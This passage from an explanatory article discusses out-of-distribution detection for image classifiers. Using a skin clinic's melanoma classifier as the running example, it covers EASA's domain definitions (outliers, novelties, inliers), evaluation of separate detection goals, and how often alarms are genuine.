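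The speed-limit sign at night is a harder case. A detector fitted to the training images will not flag it because it resembles them, and the model may well read it correctly, but nobody has approved the car for these conditions. A light sensor would enforce that restriction better than any score that measures distance from the training data. Hodge and colleagues would avoid the situation by training only on images from inside the domain. That makes the boundary easier to monitor but discards images that might have made the model more accurate.

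A system can also leave its domain without any change to the model. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and then imported to the UK, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. Even in one place, the expected inputs depend on the job. They point out that a cleaning robot and a robot that delivers medicines will encounter different things in the same hospital.

### How aviation guidance defines a domain

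The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains how to define a domain in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, from March 2024. Issue 02 is early guidance, meant to prepare companies for future requirements. EASA published a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and still listed it as proposed in a paper for a conference that September (EASA, 2026).

EASA separates the operating conditions for the whole system from those for its machine-learning component. An aircraft system might have limits on weather, for example, while the component also needs limits on the brightness, contrast and vibration blur of camera images. Torens and Gupta (2025) list altitude, lighting, weather and permitted area as possible parameters, and give the example of a system that may operate only between 10 am and 2 pm.

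Each parameter has a range and a distribution, and the range for one can depend on the value of another. The component's ranges are often narrower than the system's, because the model may perform well enough in only part of the system's domain. In rare cases they can be wider, if that improves the model's performance.

EASA also has separate names for three kinds of problem:

- An outlier is outside the range of at least one parameter. If the skin clinic has approved one model of dermatoscope, a photograph from any other model is an outlier.
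- A novelty is inside every listed range, but would have been outside if the developers had included a parameter that they overlooked. If the clinic forgot to specify where images come from, a generated mole could satisfy every condition and would be a novelty.
- An inlier is a wrong value that falls inside the ranges because of an error in handling the data, such as a temperature in Fahrenheit that the system reads as Celsius. At the clinic, it might be a photograph from the second dermatoscope with a header that some program copied from another file.

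A range check can catch outliers but not novelties or inliers. Novelties require a new line in the definition of the expected distribution, and inliers require better data handling.

EASA uses "out of distribution" (OOD) for data from a different distribution than the training set, so an input can be OOD and still inside the domain. EASA therefore asks for two functions in its guidance, one to monitor the domain and one to detect OOD inputs. In the traffic-sign example, the domain monitor should stop the car from relying on the sign detector at night, and the OOD detector should flag the rare sign.

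Nobody can test every combination of conditions. Stefani (2026) notes that EASA's guidance requires applicants to demonstrate the "completeness" of the domain, while Ferreira and colleagues say that validating all of it is impossible because images and other sensor data have so many dimensions. Even a rough definition with ten parameters, each divided into five levels, has almost 9.8 million combinations.

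EASA expects experts to review whether the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete, which is a more achievable standard. But according to Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on how to translate assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the component.

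### A separate test for each goal

Whoever writes a reference statement needs to define both which inputs a system should expect and what a detector should achieve. In *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, Techapanurak and Okatani (2021) proposed three goals and tested detectors on each separately.

The first is to detect irrelevant inputs, such as a photo of a sofa given to an app that recognises dog breeds. The app only needs to ignore the photo.

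Detecting novel classes matters when the developers want the model to learn them later. Techapanurak and Okatani give the example of a system meant to recognise every insect on Earth, which should save a picture of a rare species for future training. Detecting the new species is the same problem as detecting an irrelevant input, such as a picture of a sofa, but harder because the new insect resembles familiar ones. They did not try to distinguish irrelevant inputs from novel classes, although the two call for different responses.

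The remaining goal is to detect a domain shift, for example when an outdoor surveillance camera ages and its pictures deteriorate. The objects still belong to known classes, so the operator mainly needs to know whether the classifier is still accurate. A monitor can estimate the error rate from many pictures at once and prompt the operator to retrain the model if the rate rises too far.

The best detector depended on whether the goal was to detect irrelevant inputs or novel classes. With pretrained networks, nearly every method was close to perfect at detecting irrelevant inputs, such as food or cars shown to a dog classifier, and the Mahalanobis score did slightly better than most on some datasets. The table gives AUROCs for novel classes, also with pretrained networks. "Cosine" compares the direction of an image's features with the direction for each class.

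| Detector | Five new dog breeds | 47 new foods |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.7% | 84.6% |
| Cosine | 94.1% | 85.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 78.7% | 61.9% |

A company that chose the Mahalanobis score from the tests on irrelevant inputs would therefore have a poor detector for new breeds. The dog results also depend on pretraining. Techapanurak and Okatani kept some breeds that the network had already seen in ImageNet, because this could easily happen in practice. When they trained the network from scratch, MSP fell to 61.1% and the Mahalanobis score to 52.3%. These results are from 2021, but the later comparisons on BROAD show similar reversals.

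Farquhar and Gal wrote their reporting template for researchers, but a company that sells a detector to a hospital could state the scope of its tests in the same way. The hospital can do little with an AUROC of 95% for "out-of-distribution images" unless it knows which images the company used to test the detector.

### The skin clinic's statement

Safety engineers usually start with the harm they want to prevent and work back to a condition they can check. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not collide with people. A laser can measure the distance to an obstacle, and the robot can compare this with its braking distance.

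Image classifiers are more difficult. The clinic wants to avoid telling a patient with melanoma that the lesion is harmless, but it can't express this as a limit on pixel values. It can, however, state which images the classifier should receive:

- Use: The classifier advises a dermatologist, who makes the diagnosis.
- Classes: Each image shows one melanoma, mole or keratosis.
- Device: Photographs come from the model of dermatoscope that took the training images.
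- Marks: Hair, gel bubbles, ruler markings and ink may appear on the skin, but must not touch the lesion.
- File: The file is a JPEG that matches the checksum from the camera and decodes without a warning.
- Origin: The image is a photograph of one of the clinic's patients, with a valid signature from the camera.

The clinic can check the device, file and signature almost directly. It has to estimate the class and the position of any marks from the image itself, so its detectors will make mistakes about these.

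The line about marks also has to reflect what the classifier can do. Ink lowered accuracy in the tests by Anthony and colleagues, so allowing it would be unwise without further work. Suppose the clinic has trained its classifier on inked photographs and found it as accurate on these as on clean ones. The five files from the beginning then get these verdicts:

| Input | What changed | Verdict | Response | Measure of success |
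|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole, second manufacturer's dermatoscope | Device | OOD | Refer to a dermatologist and label a sample from the device | Share of files from unapproved devices that the system stops |
| Rash | Class | OOD | Refer to a dermatologist | Share of rashes flagged, at a fixed false-alarm rate on listed lesions |
| Mole with ink beside it | Marks on the skin | In-distribution | Classify | Accuracy and false-alarm rate on inked photographs |
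| Half-decoded file | File | OOD | Request the file again | Share of deliberately damaged files that the system rejects |
| Generated mole | Origin | OOD | Ask where it came from and examine the patient | Share of generated images stopped, and of real photographs wrongly queried |

So four of the five are out-of-distribution. The measures of success differ because a single AUROC would combine tasks with different aims. For example, a detector that perfectly separates inked mole photographs from clean ones would be a failure, because the clinic wants the classifier to handle both.

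### Changing one line

Suppose the clinic buys several of the second manufacturer's dermatoscopes and adds them to the device line. The photograph of the mole becomes in-distribution, and the correct response changes from referring it to classifying it. The other four verdicts stay the same. The edit changes neither the photograph nor the classifier, so the clinic should make it only after measuring the classifier's accuracy on images from the new device.

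A small sample can be misleading. If the clinic labels 200 photographs and 10% of the lesions are melanomas, only 20 photographs test whether the classifier can recognise melanoma. If it recognises 18 of them, its success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The clinic would need to collect more photographs of melanomas before relying on the new device.

If the clinic adds rashes to the class line, they become in-distribution, but the classifier still has no label for them and will always get them wrong. Rashes would then be in the domain but missing from the training data, like the rare traffic sign. The clinic would have to retrain the classifier with a fourth class, and should keep referring rashes until it has.

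Other edits to the statement also change one verdict each. Banning ink makes the inked mole OOD, which brings the OOD total to five. If the clinic allowed ink but accepted every dermatoscope, every skin condition, any file that opens and images from any source, the total would be zero. Such a loose statement might suit an archive that sorts pictures by subject, but not a system that advises on cancer.

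### How often an alarm is genuine

Hodge and colleagues recommend stating requirements for a detector as measurable rates, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". But the share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how often each kind of shift occurs, as in the earlier example of rare generated images.

Let n₀ be the number of expected images and f the share of them that the detector flags. For each kind of shift k, let n_k be the number of images and c_k the share that the detector catches. Then

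share of genuine alarms = Σ n_k c_k / (Σ n_k c_k + n₀ f).

Suppose the clinic relies on one general detector and receives 10,000 images a year, with the rates in the table. In an ordinary year, 20 images come from an unapproved dermatoscope. In another year, a partner clinic takes 2,000 images with one.

| Kind of image | Share flagged | Images, ordinary year | Alarms, ordinary year | Images, partner year | Alarms, partner year |
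|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 5% | 9,840 | 492 | 7,860 | 393 |
| Unapproved dermatoscope | 50% | 20 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Rash | 60% | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Damaged file | 90% | 30 | 27 | 30 | 27 |
| Generated | 10% | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 590 | 10,000 | 1,481 |

In the ordinary year, 98 of the 590 alarms (17%) are genuine, compared with 1,088 of 1,481 (73%) in the partner year. The detector and its threshold are the same in both years, so the higher figure doesn't mean the detector has become better at finding rashes, which make up 10% of the alarms in the ordinary year and 4% in the partner year.

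Suppose a stricter threshold flags 1% of expected images and catches 25% of images from an unapproved dermatoscope, 40% of rashes, 80% of damaged files and 4% of generated images. In the ordinary year, the clinic would get about 168 alarms, of which 41% would be genuine. The stricter threshold would avoid 394 false alarms but miss about 29 more OOD images, including 20 rashes. It is therefore better only if missing one of these images does less harm than reviewing about 14 expected ones.

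Adding specific checks can make the general detector look worse even when the clinic as a whole is safer. Suppose a header check stops all 20 images from the unapproved dermatoscope and a checksum stops all 30 damaged files, with no false alarms. The general detector, returned to its original threshold, then receives only the rashes, the generated images and the expected images. The share of its alarms that are genuine falls from 17% to 11%, but the clinic now stops 111 OOD images instead of 98.

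The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on the reference statement. If the clinic approves the partner's dermatoscope but leaves the detector unchanged, the detector still raises 1,481 alarms in the partner year. The 1,000 alarms on images from that dermatoscope are now false, so 88 are genuine, or 6%. If the clinic refits the detector with images from both devices, and the refitted detector flags 5% of the images from each, the total falls to 581 alarms, of which 15% are genuine. The clinic should therefore check whether the detector and its threshold still fit whenever it changes a line of the statement.
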